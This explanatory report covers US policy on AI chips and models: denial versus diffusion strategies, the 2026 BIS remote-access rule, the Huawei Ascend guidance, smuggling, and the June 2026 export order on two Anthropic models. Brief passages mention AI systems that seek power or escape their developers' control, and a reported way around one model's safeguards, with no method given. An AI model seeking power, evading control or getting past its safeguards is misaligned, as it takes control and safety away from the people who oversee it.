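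The forecasters expect China to make significant numbers of its own advanced chips in the early 2030s if enforcement is weak. They think strict controls that also covered chipmaking equipment and components could delay Chinese independence until the late 2030s. If AI progress is slower than they expect and the crucial period falls in the 2030s, they think China will be in a strong position. They would prefer an international framework to a race.

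Even if all this is right, a rival that is six months behind still has a model to offer the rest of the world. Denying China chips can shut its AI out of foreign markets only if the shortage also keeps China from serving customers there. CNAS (2025) argues that export controls have limited China's ability to sell its AI systems abroad as well as slowing its progress at home. This is plausible for Chinese data centres and chips, which China can hardly spare, but much less plausible for open-weight models, because the foreign customer supplies the compute.

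Rhodium Group reports that Chinese models have trailed American ones by 3 to 14 months since 2023. Graylin says the gap has shrunk from 12–14 months to two or three, while American controls were tightening. The chip shortage seems to hold Chinese developers back. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, reportedly told investors in May 2026 that the gap with the United States came mainly from a lack of compute. But the shortage has not stopped Chinese companies from making models that foreigners want to use.

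### Whether denial speeds up substitution

Graylin's main objection to denial is that it pushes China to replace American technology faster. Some Chinese developers already tune their models for domestic chips, and the long-term plan is to sell complete systems abroad. As China depends less on American suppliers, the United States has less to threaten it with. The Wilson Center similarly argues that each sale an American company loses to a Chinese competitor takes funds from American research and adds them to Chinese research.

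There are signs that China wanted its own suppliers regardless of the controls, though nobody can observe what it would have done without them. It began building up its memory-chip industry about a decade ago, well before the main American controls on AI chips in 2022. Graylin reports that after Washington allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, Beijing required companies to get approval to buy it, and by spring 2026 Nvidia had apparently sold none. The controls probably made an existing policy more urgent and guaranteed customers for Chinese suppliers.

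Defenders of denial can also point out that Chinese chips are slow to replace American ones. Rhodium Group estimates that in 2027 China could make enough processors for between 1.2 million and somewhat over 6 million of Huawei's AI chips, depending on how many work and how much factory capacity goes to them. Nvidia shipped 6 million of its more advanced Blackwell chips in the year to the third quarter of 2025. Huawei's chips also need fast memory, which American rules now stop foreign suppliers from selling to China, and Chinese producers have not yet shown they can make it in quantity. Huawei's main AI server system uses about 2.5 times as much electricity as Nvidia's for the same computing power. That matters less in China, which has plenty of electricity, than in the foreign markets where Huawei would have to compete.

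Graylin accepts that the controls had a short-term effect and could gain time in a conflict. The disagreement is therefore largely about how much that time matters. If AI transforms military and economic power within a few years, a five-year delay could be decisive. If the change takes decades, the United States may have used up its leverage for a temporary advantage. In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) go further and argue that export controls cannot stop the spread of the most advanced AI at all.

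### Spreading American technology and withholding it

The United States can pursue both crowding out, which requires exporting chips, and denial, which requires withholding them, as long as it exports to some countries and not others. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Closing Window to Win* combines the two, arguing that controls on China have bought time that American companies should use to spread their technology everywhere else.

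The conflict arises over countries that deal with both sides. If Washington refuses chips for a large data centre in Saudi Arabia, it leaves a market open to Chinese suppliers. Saudi Arabia, which has faced such restrictions, formed more joint ventures with Chinese companies and invested $400 million in the Chinese AI developer Zhipu. If Washington approves the chips, people on the site could steal model weights, or the Saudi government could seize the building. Chinese companies could also rent the computing power remotely, as they already do elsewhere. An American data centre abroad can therefore help crowd out Chinese cloud companies while also supplying Chinese AI developers, unless the rules on remote access work.

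In December 2024 the Carnegie Endowment published a study of this debate, based on dozens of interviews, which found that people's views depended heavily on how soon they expected powerful AI. Those who expected sudden breakthroughs within a few years mostly wanted to keep the technology among close allies, while those who thought AI would spread slowly, as electricity did, mostly wanted to sell it widely. Those who favored selling widely cited Britain's attempt to keep its textile machinery secret during the Industrial Revolution, which limited British companies' markets and helped foreign competitors. They also cited American controls on commercial satellites, which may have helped rival space industries grow.

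The Carnegie Endowment (2025) described the Diffusion Framework as a compromise between controlling the most powerful systems, promoting American exports and using those exports as leverage over undecided countries. Close allies could buy chips almost freely, while more than 140 other countries faced limits. The big American cloud companies had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States and could place no more than 7% in any one middle-tier country.

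The Wilson Center objected that these limits put India and Tuvalu in the same category and left 22 NATO members outside the top tier. It would have kept the licences and security rules but dropped the caps. Poland's deputy prime minister called the country's exclusion incomprehensible. Oracle said the rule should have been called the "Export Control Framework for the Advancement of Alibaba, Huawei, Tencent, and SMIC". (SMIC is China's leading contract chipmaker.)

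The harm continued after the rule ended. A country that has seen Washington ration chips has a reason to keep a second supplier, even if it can now buy as many as it wants. Egan reports that the Dutch parliament voted for a national cloud platform to end dependence on American companies, and that the European Union plans to raise the equivalent of $230 billion for AI investment, partly because it considers its dependence on foreign infrastructure a risk. Denying access too widely makes it harder to crowd out foreign competitors, because customers who expect to lose access are less willing to be locked in to American suppliers.

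### A decisive lead

Both of those strategies work through markets, but a decisive lead would not depend on customers. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a *decisive strategic advantage* as a lead in technology and other resources big enough to let its owner achieve "complete world domination". A country with that much power could forbid others to build advanced AI, or disable what they had built.

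The usual account of how AI could provide such a lead begins with AI systems that do AI research. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) illustrates how AI progress might speed up further progress with the example of a system that does first-rate research at 100 times human speed and whose owner runs 10,000 copies. Even a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into a year. A three-month head start could then amount to two and a half years of progress at the old pace, provided the rival did not achieve the same speed-up in the meantime.

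Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that any single step in capability would be decisive. In their example, AI improves through numbered levels, and the owner of a level 30 system might dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29. Dominance would therefore require a large lead. Rivals can narrow the gap by learning from the leader's published work and training their own models on the outputs of its models. They can also steal the weights, since no leading developer can yet reliably keep out a well-resourced state. A very fast cycle of AI research might still produce a large lead, but it would also raise the chance that the leader loses control of its own systems, in which case no country would have the advantage.

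Even a large lead might not let a government impose its will. Mateusz, a researcher writing for the group Convergence Analysis, points to the American wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, where the United States was far stronger than its opponents and still failed to get the political outcomes it wanted. These cases are weaker evidence than they look, because Washington was trying to remake governments and societies, and wrecking a rival's data centres would be a narrower goal. But a nuclear-armed rival could retaliate, so the lead would also have to overcome its deterrent.

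### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and his co-authors, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, think such a lead is possible in principle but that rivals would try to prevent it. An American crash programme to build *superintelligence*, AI vastly better than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, would endanger China if the United States lost control of the system and leave China at American mercy if it did not. China would therefore have a strong reason to sabotage the project before it succeeded, and the United States would have the same reason to sabotage a Chinese one.

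Hendrycks and colleagues call this situation *mutual assured AI malfunction*, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side can attack without being destroyed in return. Sabotage could range from covert interference to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, physical attacks on data centres. If each government expects the other to respond this way, neither should try for a decisive lead. They believe the major powers are already in this standoff, because large data centres are easy to find and hard to protect. To keep the standoff stable, they want governments to make clear what would provoke a response, build large data centres far from cities, and allow inspections that distinguish a threatening project from an ordinary commercial service.

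One of Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's criticisms is that sabotage can delay progress but not stop it. Better algorithms and chips steadily reduce the computing power needed for a given result, and developers may learn to train models across many smaller sites, so there may eventually be no single project to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues partly agree. They do not expect the standoff to last for decades, and they hope governments will use it to negotiate ways of checking on each other's projects.

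Another criticism is that sabotage could escalate. As AI projects become more valuable, their owners will protect them better against hackers and insiders. If covert sabotage stops working, the threat would depend on missiles. A government might also be wrong about what is happening inside a data centre and attack one that poses no threat. Inspections would reduce that danger, but they require cooperation between governments that distrust each other enough to plan sabotage.

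Deterrence also works only if a government believes that its rival sees advanced AI as a mortal danger and is prepared to act on that view. Nuclear weapons had already shown their power when the superpowers settled into deterrence, but the point at which AI becomes decisive is uncertain and keeps moving. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that governments under this kind of pressure might build AI systems designed to defeat an enemy, and that such systems could be more inclined to seek power and harder to control. A delay, however, would give researchers more time to make AI safe.

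They do not reject deterrence outright, because an unrestrained race could also lead to war. They could not determine whether deterrence or an unrestrained race carries the greater risk of nuclear escalation.

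## Cutting off chips and rented computing

The United States has tried to hold back rival AI mainly by withholding chips. This is difficult because factories in Taiwan and South Korea make most AI hardware, so the United States needs legal authority over goods that may never enter the country. It is also difficult because a Chinese company can train a model on rented chips outside China.

### How American law reaches a chip made in Taiwan

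The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, claims authority over foreign-made goods through the *foreign direct product rule*. An item meets the rule's production test if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if the factory that made it relies on equipment that is itself such a product. If the destination or customer is also restricted, the seller needs a licence, even when no American company takes part in the sale.

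An Nvidia chip shipped from TSMC's factory in Taiwan to a Chinese company's data centre in Malaysia meets both tests. It meets one because the buyer is Chinese. It meets the production test because engineers designed it with American software and American companies built some of the machines that etched and coated it. Nearly every advanced chip meets the production test for the same reasons, including chips that no American company designed.

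In 2020 Washington applied a version of the rule to Huawei, which led TSMC to stop making Huawei's chips. BIS wrote a version for AI chips in 2022, and *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended the approach. The version for AI chips now applies to shipments to any country, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A foreign product is usually exempt from American rules if American parts make up only a small share of its value. BIS has withdrawn that exemption for hardware bound for the data centres it now restricts, so Nvidia chips assembled into a server in Malaysia remain under American control.

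### Four years of changing rules

On October 7, 2022, BIS introduced controls on advanced chips, the computers that contain them, and chipmaking equipment (BIS, 2023). A year later it closed a gap by blocking shipments of chips to third countries if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China, so a Chinese company could no longer have them delivered to a subsidiary in Singapore.

The Framework for AI Diffusion of January 2025 extended licensing to the whole world. It put 18 favoured countries in the top tier, countries with national caps in the middle, and arms-embargoed countries such as China and Russia at the bottom. The law firm Hughes Hubbard & Reed, in *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025), likened it to the Allied rationing of the First World War. A company in a capped country, such as India, Israel, Poland or the UAE, could escape the cap by winning a special certification,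 which would have allowed it more than six times as much computing power as the rest of the country could share. To qualify, it had to reconsider its business with embargoed countries. The rule therefore limited foreign firms' chips and also gave those firms a reason to drop Chinese partners.

BIS abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, days before companies had to start complying. It kept the older controls on China and on Chinese companies abroad, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, but did not replace the rule. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* loosened the policy towards China by moving some chip sales, including those of Nvidia's H200, to case-by-case review. But Beijing held up the purchases, and by November Nvidia said it was no longer shipping the chip.

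### Why rented chips escaped

Export-control law developed to control things that cross borders, such as machines, blueprints and software. When a company in Shanghai rents a chip in Johor, the chip stays in Johor, and the company sends data and instructions over the internet and gets results back. BIS used to accept that this was not an export. According to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS advised that a company renting out computing power "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology" to the user.

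Data-centre companies built a business on that reading. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of AI chips as sales to China fell. The chip analyst Dylan Patel said on ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* in January 2025 that Malaysia had been adding about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, roughly what Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. He attributed much of it to ByteDance and other Chinese companies.

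Before it tried a ban, BIS warned suppliers in May 2025 that training AI models for Chinese companies could be a sign of military or weapons use, and that a foreign company doing such work might be added to the *Entity List*, which names organisations that need a licence to receive controlled American technology. In guidance of May 31, 2026, BIS (2026) repeated that chips for Chinese-headquartered companies needed a licence wherever they were sent. It also assured bona fide data-centre operators that they did not have to stop their existing work.

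### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The current rule took effect on November 19, 2026. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre outside the United States if the supplier knows that the site provides, or will provide, a "significant" volume of computing power to companies from certain countries. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) defines these as companies whose head office, or whose ultimate parent's head office, is in Macau or in one of the 22 countries under an American arms embargo, which include China, Russia and Iran. BIS reviews licence applications case by case.

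"Significant" means more than 12 million units of *total processing performance* (TPP), added up over all the chips involved. A chip's TPP is twice the number of multiply-and-add steps it can perform per second, in trillions, times the number of bits in each operation. An H100 can perform about 989.5 trillion 8-bit steps a second, which gives 2 × 989.5 × 8, or 15,832. Dividing 12 million by that number puts the threshold at 758 H100s. National Law Review works out the equivalent for newer hardware:

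| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to pass the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 chip | 15,832 | 758 |
| Nvidia B200 chip | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 chip | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B200 chips | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| Rack of 72 B300 chips | 3,888,000 | 4 |

That is very little computing power by the standards of leading developers. OpenAI was using about 2,300 times as much at the end of 2025. The Diffusion Rule would have let a customer buy more than twice the threshold every year without a licence.

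The low threshold is also hard to avoid by spreading work across sites. BIS counts "linked data centres" together, meaning sites that pool resources over a network and balance work between them. If Chinese companies rent about half a million H100-equivalents abroad, roughly a fifth of ChinaTalk's estimate of their total, they would need some 700 unconnected sites to keep each one below the threshold. But the Chinese law firm AnJie Broad, in *BIS海外云算力限制的适用范围与边界* (2026), finds it unclear whether the threshold applies to each customer or to all the covered customers at a site. If it applies to each customer, one large data centre could serve dozens of Chinese companies that each rent 700 chips.

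Two kinds of computing stay outside the rule. One is a "commercial recommender system", which ranks or suggests existing products or posts, provided the supplier reports the arrangement. ByteDance could keep renting chips used only to choose TikTok videos, but the exemption ends if the same arrangement also serves a chatbot. The other is computing in the United States. Chips installed there have not left the country, so the new requirement does not apply to a Chinese company that rents them in Texas. American officials have other legal powers over a site in Texas, but the rule is oddly stricter on an American company's data centre in Norway than on its data centre at home.

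BIS also extended its controls to middlemen. A licence may be required when the direct customer has no Chinese owner but is training a model for a Chinese company or supplying one to it. The law firm Holland & Knight points out in *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) that chip suppliers must therefore find out about their customers' customers. If a Japanese start-up rented 1,000 H100s in Thailand to train a model on contract for a company in Hangzhou, the supplier would need a licence just as if the Hangzhou company had rented the chips itself.

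Anyone sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now needs a licence, whatever the chips are for, because BIS thinks diversion is likely there. Recipients with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. Microsoft can therefore keep equipping a site in Malaysia, while a Malaysian competitor has to wait for approval. The exemption does not release American operators from the limits on serving Chinese customers. Holland & Knight also lists the UAE among the countries covered, with an exemption for approved companies. BIS says countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or a worse status under American export rules.

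The rules also cover chips already abroad. If a data centre begins to sell significant computing power to a Chinese company, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer of the chips, and the operator needs a licence even if it had no part in importing them. Operators that were already serving such customers had 90 days to get one. Lin (2026), in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*, reports that BIS guidance of December 1 confirmed the deadline as February 17, 2027. According to AnJie Broad's interpretation, an operator must hold the licence by then, not merely have applied. An operator that continues without a licence risks fines, the loss of future chip supplies and being placed on the Entity List.

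### How an operator would recognise a restricted customer

Suppose a company registered in Singapore asks a data centre in Malaysia for 1,000 H200 chips. The operator can see at once that the quantity is well over the threshold, since 1,000 times 15,832 is 15.8 million. Checking the company's identity takes more work, because the operator has to trace its ownership up to the ultimate parent and find where that parent has its headquarters. The company's place of registration, its founders' nationality and the presence of a few Chinese shareholders are not enough to decide the matter.

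The data centre operator also has to ask who ordered the work, who decides what the model should do, who will receive it, and whether the customer resells computing time. A company with no Chinese owner could still fail the check on any of these points. The operator must then give the results to its chip suppliers, because BIS expects a supplier to show what checks the data centre made. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of a forbidden use unless the supplier resolves the doubt first.

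These checks depend on documents, and a shell company can show a clean chain of ownership and a plausible business plan. The operator can see how many chips a customer uses and for how long, which makes large training runs hard to hide, but it usually cannot see what the customer is training or for whom.

Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues proposed a broader version of this role for cloud companies in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024). Computing providers would act as intermediaries between governments and AI developers, much as banks do under laws against money laundering. They would secure their facilities, keep records of large customers, verify what those customers report and, in some cases, cut off those that break the rules. The proposal would also cover data centres inside the United States, and it would attach duties to the service itself. BIS's rule instead puts the legal duty on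 whoever supplies or holds the chips, partly because BIS's authority is clearer there.

### Doubts about the legal authority

BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it explicit power over remote access. The bill has passed the House of Representatives, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), but it will lapse unless the Senate acts before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. WilmerHale concludes that BIS's authority for all parts of the rule is unclear. A company challenging the rule could point out that BIS asked for a power it now says it already has.

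BIS's answer is to regulate the chips rather than the rental service. Moving a chip from a permitted use to a forbidden one is a transfer, which the law plainly allows BIS to control. This works better for a data centre that changes customers than for one that has served the same Chinese company since it opened. BIS told the latter's operator that it could apply for a licence, but WilmerHale notes that the agency did not identify the prohibition the licence would lift.

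BIS also claims that some of these rentals were already illegal under the 2023 rule. It reads the rule's words "for an entity" as covering chips whose main remote user was Chinese, meaning one that took more than half of a data centre's computing power. It has invited companies involved in such rentals to report themselves. Many of them had relied on BIS's own advice about cloud services, and Morrison Foerster calls the agency's claims about past deployments contestable. In its announcement, BIS (2026) attributed the new rule to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale takes as a sign that agencies were split over issuing it.

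### Early effects on Chinese developers

The loss would be large if the rule stayed in force. According to ABC News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026), the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated in October that rented chips abroad could supply about a third of China's AI computing by the end of 2027. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China" and would probably affect the training schedule for the company's next models. Alibaba warned that it might have to change some of its plans for data centres abroad.

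The first delays have already appeared. Zhipu expected to release its GLM-5.5 model in November 2026, but Lin cites a Reuters report of November 26 that it was behind schedule. One source said the new restrictions could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. The rule was only a week old then, and existing rentals could continue until February, so the project must have had other problems too. American developers had also been disrupting distillation, in which a company trains its model on the outputs of a better one.

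A person familiar with Moonshot said its major releases, now about six months apart, could come more than a year apart if it lost all access to computing abroad. It may keep some access, since BIS can grant licences and smaller rentals stay legal. But the rule affects developers unevenly, and one that cuts China's total computing by a fifth could remove most of what a single company uses. Paul Triolo, a consultant at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told Lin that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on foreign data centres than do developers that mix Nvidia chips with Chinese ones.

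Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the damage to fall mainly on *pretraining*, the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, because that stage needs the most computing power. Chan expects Chinese models to fall further behind in the near term.

### The attempt to ban Huawei's chips everywhere

The rules on rented computing restrict Chinese companies' access to American technology, but in May 2025 BIS also tried to stop people anywhere in the world from using a Chinese product. On the day it dropped the Diffusion Rule, it published guidance on Huawei's Ascend chips, the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's. In its press release, BIS first said the guidance established that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world violates U.S. export controls". Within days it replaced this with a softer statement that it was alerting industry to the risks of using advanced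 Chinese chips, including specific Ascend models. According to Mondaq, the guidance itself stated that using such chips "risks violating" American rules, and advised companies to confirm with the supplier that it had all the necessary authorisations.

The legal theory has several steps:

1. Huawei has been on the Entity List since 2019, so suppliers need a licence to provide it with controlled technology.
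2. Under the foreign direct product rule, that includes chips that a foreign factory makes for Huawei with American software or equipment.
3. BIS presumes that the makers of Ascend chips used such tools and had no licence, so somebody broke the law when the chips came off the production line.
4. A general prohibition in American export rules forbids anyone to buy, sell, store, service or use an item while knowing that a violation has occurred in connection with it.

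By this reasoning, a hospital in Thailand that runs an Ascend server breaks American law, even though it bought a Chinese product from a Chinese company. The guidance also makes it harder for buyers to plead ignorance, since BIS has now publicly explained why it considers the chips illegal. The third step is the easiest to dispute because it rests on a presumption. A buyer could in theory show that a particular chip was made with authorisation or without American tools, and the change in wording from "violates" to "risks violating" allows for that, but few buyers could prove either in practice.

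China's commerce ministry responded that anyone who carried out or helped carry out the American measure might be breaking China's law against foreign sanctions. The United States could therefore punish a multinational operating in both countries for using Ascend chips, while China could punish it for refusing them on American orders.

BIS can fine a foreign company or put it on the Entity List, but this deters only companies with something to lose. Zhipu has been on the list since January 2025, and it works openly with Huawei, as does DeepSeek. Buyers in the Gulf and Southeast Asia need Nvidia chips and American cloud services, and Huawei's reported attempts to export Ascend chips there stalled for fear of an American backlash. The guidance is therefore least useful in China, where most Ascend chips are, and most useful in third countries. It would lose force there too once Huawei could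 supply enough good chips for a country to do without Nvidia.

### Smuggling and chips already in place

Even while renting was legal, smugglers supplied about a third of China's computing power, by Epoch AI's median estimate. They usually sell servers to a buyer in a country that faces no ban and then move them on to China, so BIS now requires licences for the five diversion-prone countries. American officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company that also rented computing power to Chinese customers, of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* mentions that Nvidia's B300 chips, which are barred from China, turned up in a data centre used by China Telecom.

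Renting and smuggling chips are partly substitutes. According to National Law Review, companies had little reason to smuggle chips they could apparently rent legally. Closing the rental market therefore raises what smugglers can charge, but the new licences also make it harder for them to buy chips. Nobody can yet tell which effect will be larger.

Shortly before the rule appeared, Nvidia set its own, much looser limit on rentals, telling data-centre operators that at least 51% of their business had to come from non-Chinese customers. A site with 10,000 H100s could have met that limit while renting 4,900 to Chinese companies, more than six times BIS's threshold.

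The rule does not recover chips that are already in China. Chinese companies can keep running them for years, and anyone who owns chips elsewhere and doesn't expect to need more American hardware has less to fear from BIS. But existing chips make up a smaller share of the world's computing power over time, which helps the United States. If the world's AI computing power kept growing as fast as it did in 2025, a country that added no chips would see its share fall to a third of its current level within a year. Old chips will still run existing models long after there are too few of them to train competitive new ones.

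### Huawei as a substitute

Whether the controls keep working depends on how soon China can make its own chips in large numbers. Rhodium Group forecasts production of between 1.2 million and somewhat over 6 million Huawei AI chips in 2027, a range wide enough to support opposite conclusions.

Reliability matters as well as the number of chips. Triolo calls 2027 "a critical year" because Chinese developers have yet to show that Huawei's systems can sustain long training runs at the level of leading Western developers. Thousands of chips have to work in step during such a run, and one failure can stop all of them until engineers restart from a saved copy. If each chip failed on average once in five years, a cluster of 10,000 would have a failure about every four and a half hours. A system that recovers slowly can waste much of its rated computing power, so counting chips overstates what Huawei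 can offer for training. Failures are less disruptive when a system is answering users' questions, because that work is divided among small groups of chips.

Zhipu and DeepSeek have been adapting their software to Ascend chips with Huawei's help, and Chan thinks developers who have done so will have a head start. Alibaba has its own chip, the Zhenwu V900, which its chief executive called the most powerful in China in September 2026. Chan's test of success is a leading model trained from start to finish on Chinese chips.

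BIS is also trying to stop Chinese designers from having chips made at foreign factories. In 2024 the research firm TechInsights found a processor made by TSMC inside a Huawei Ascend product, and suspicion fell on a Chinese design company that had placed the order. The November 2026 rule gives factories fewer ways to treat an advanced chip as uncontrolled when they cannot vouch for its designer. The rule also affects companies in friendly countries. Holland & Knight points to Israeli chip designers, which cannot qualify for the standard authorisation and face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them by name.

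### Foreign suppliers and Chinese minerals

The foreign direct product rule lets Washington claim authority over sales by TSMC in Taiwan, SK Hynix in South Korea and ASML in the Netherlands, but American companies cannot make leading AI chips without them. Punishing ASML for a forbidden sale to China would endanger the supply of machines needed to make Nvidia's chips, so American governments have usually bargained with allied governments. The Netherlands and Japan adopted their own limits on chipmaking equipment in 2023, and when BIS extended the direct product rule to such equipment in December 2024, it exempted both countries. The arrangement works while those governments agree with American aims. If one of them decided it had given up enough Chinese business, Washington could force it to comply only by risking America's own chip supply.

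China's leverage comes from the minerals that go into chips, magnets and other electronics. It began to require export licences for gallium and germanium in 2023, and in December 2024, a day after BIS announced its new controls, it banned their sale to the United States. In April 2025 it added seven rare earths to the licensing requirement. Ford had to halt production at a Chicago car plant for lack of magnets. That summer Washington lifted new restrictions on selling chip-design software to China as part of a deal to resume rare earth shipments.

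In October 2025 China went further and copied the American method, announcing that foreign companies would need a Chinese licence to export certain products if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of the products' value, with closer scrutiny for advanced chips. Three weeks later Presidents Trump and Xi agreed a truce, and China suspended the measure for a year. In return the United States suspended for a year a rule that had extended the Entity List to companies at least half-owned by those on it, to stop listed companies from buying through subsidiaries.

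## Cutting off access to American models

The US government can withhold a closed model much faster than it can withhold chips, because the developer only has to stop answering requests. It first used this power in June 2026, on two Anthropic models that officials feared Chinese or Russian military intelligence would use. No customer anywhere could use the models for two weeks.

### Eighteen days in June

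On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of a model from a class it had at first considered too dangerous to release, according to *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026). Claude Fable 5 went to the general public with strict safeguards against misuse in hacking. Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went only to members of Project Glasswing, a group of organisations that Anthropic had vetted for defensive cybersecurity work. A person close to the company told Reuters that officials had tested Fable 5 and approved its release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

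On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence to export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company did not comply. The government acted after researchers at Amazon reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards, which officials considered dangerous and Anthropic considered minor.

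Anthropic switched off both models for everyone that evening, though its older models kept working. The company said it would obey but objected that the government was recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that the same standard would halt every new release in the industry.

The two sides disagree about what led to this. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the administration had first asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and the company refused. Anthropic's defenders suspected a grudge, since the Pentagon had blacklisted the company earlier in the year for refusing to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Rozenshtein mentions reports that the government had no plans to place similar controls on other models with comparable hacking skills. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later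 told a House committee that the decision rested on the government's own assessment of the risk, according to S&P Global (2026).

More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked for the order to end, and Anthropic's engineers met officials almost every day. On June 26 Lutnick exempted a list of organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that the list covered more than 100 American companies and government agencies. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported, and left Fable 5 under the original order. Four days later he withdrew the order altogether.

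| Date in 2026 | Legal position | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 9 | No licence needed | The public | Vetted partners |
| June 12 | Licence needed for all foreigners | Nobody | Nobody |
| June 26 | Listed organisations exempt, for Mythos 5 only | Nobody | More than 100 American organisations |
| June 30 | No licence needed for either model | The public, from July 1 | The American organisations, with others to follow |

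Accounts differ on whether Mythos 5 stayed restricted after that. ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models* says the restrictions were "mostly dropped", while Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes international partners as still waiting. Lutnick wrote that a licence was "no longer required" for either model, in a post quoted by Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, so the legal bar had gone. Anthropic still limited access to Mythos 5, which it had never offered to the public, but its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) said it was coordinating with the government to bring back the other domestic and international partners. A foreign bank could therefore still be waiting for Washington's approval even though no rule required it.

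Anthropic also promised to look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to bring the licence requirement back if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by lawyers who had represented a customer suing over the order, points out that Lutnick set no criteria for doing so and offered no notice, hearing or appeal. By September he was telling an interviewer "We trust Anthropic", according to Axios' *Lutnick* (2026).

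### A private letter with the force of a rule

Lutnick used an *is-informed letter*, in which the Commerce Department privately tells one company that a certain kind of transaction now needs a licence. The requirement takes effect immediately. Most export controls are instead public rules that apply to every seller of a product. The department does not have to publish a draft or invite comments before sending a letter. Kessler told the committee that the department doesn't need formal agreement from the State, Defense and Energy departments either, although they review ordinary licence applications.

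These letters are usually narrow. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department has sent them fairly regularly to American sellers of chips and chipmaking equipment, requiring a licence for dealings with specific customers in China. A broader public rule often follows.

The June letter named a product and covered every foreigner. One of its two legal grounds was a rule that lets the Commerce Department require licences when there is an unacceptable risk that goods will reach military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia. That can explain a ban on sales to a Chinese front company, but it is much harder to see how it covers ordinary users in countries such as Canada. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this use of the rule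 unprecedented. The other ground was a power to put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used it before.

Both grounds also assume that a company exports something when its model answers a question. American rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, called a *deemed export*. Sharing a model's weights fits this rule fairly well. But the weights of a closed model stay on the developer's servers, so a control on weights alone would restrict Anthropic's foreign engineers and barely affect its customers.

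Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that ordinary use is not a release, because the user types a question and gets text back without ever seeing the weights, the design or the code. BIS said in 2016 that merely having potential access to a technology does not count as a release. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, it also treated software used over the internet as not exported, which is how it used to treat rented chips.

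The government could reply that some answers are themselves controlled technology, a possibility Rozenshtein raises, if they contain information necessary to make or use a controlled item such as a hacking tool. That would justify blocking those answers, but Lutnick's letter covered the models as a whole and did not identify any such item. The government could also argue that a user who asks enough questions can reproduce much of the model. The essay in the *Harvard Law Review* responds by comparing this to ordinary software. Programmers can slowly and imperfectly reconstruct a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, yet American rules do not count giving a foreigner the runnable version as a deemed export.

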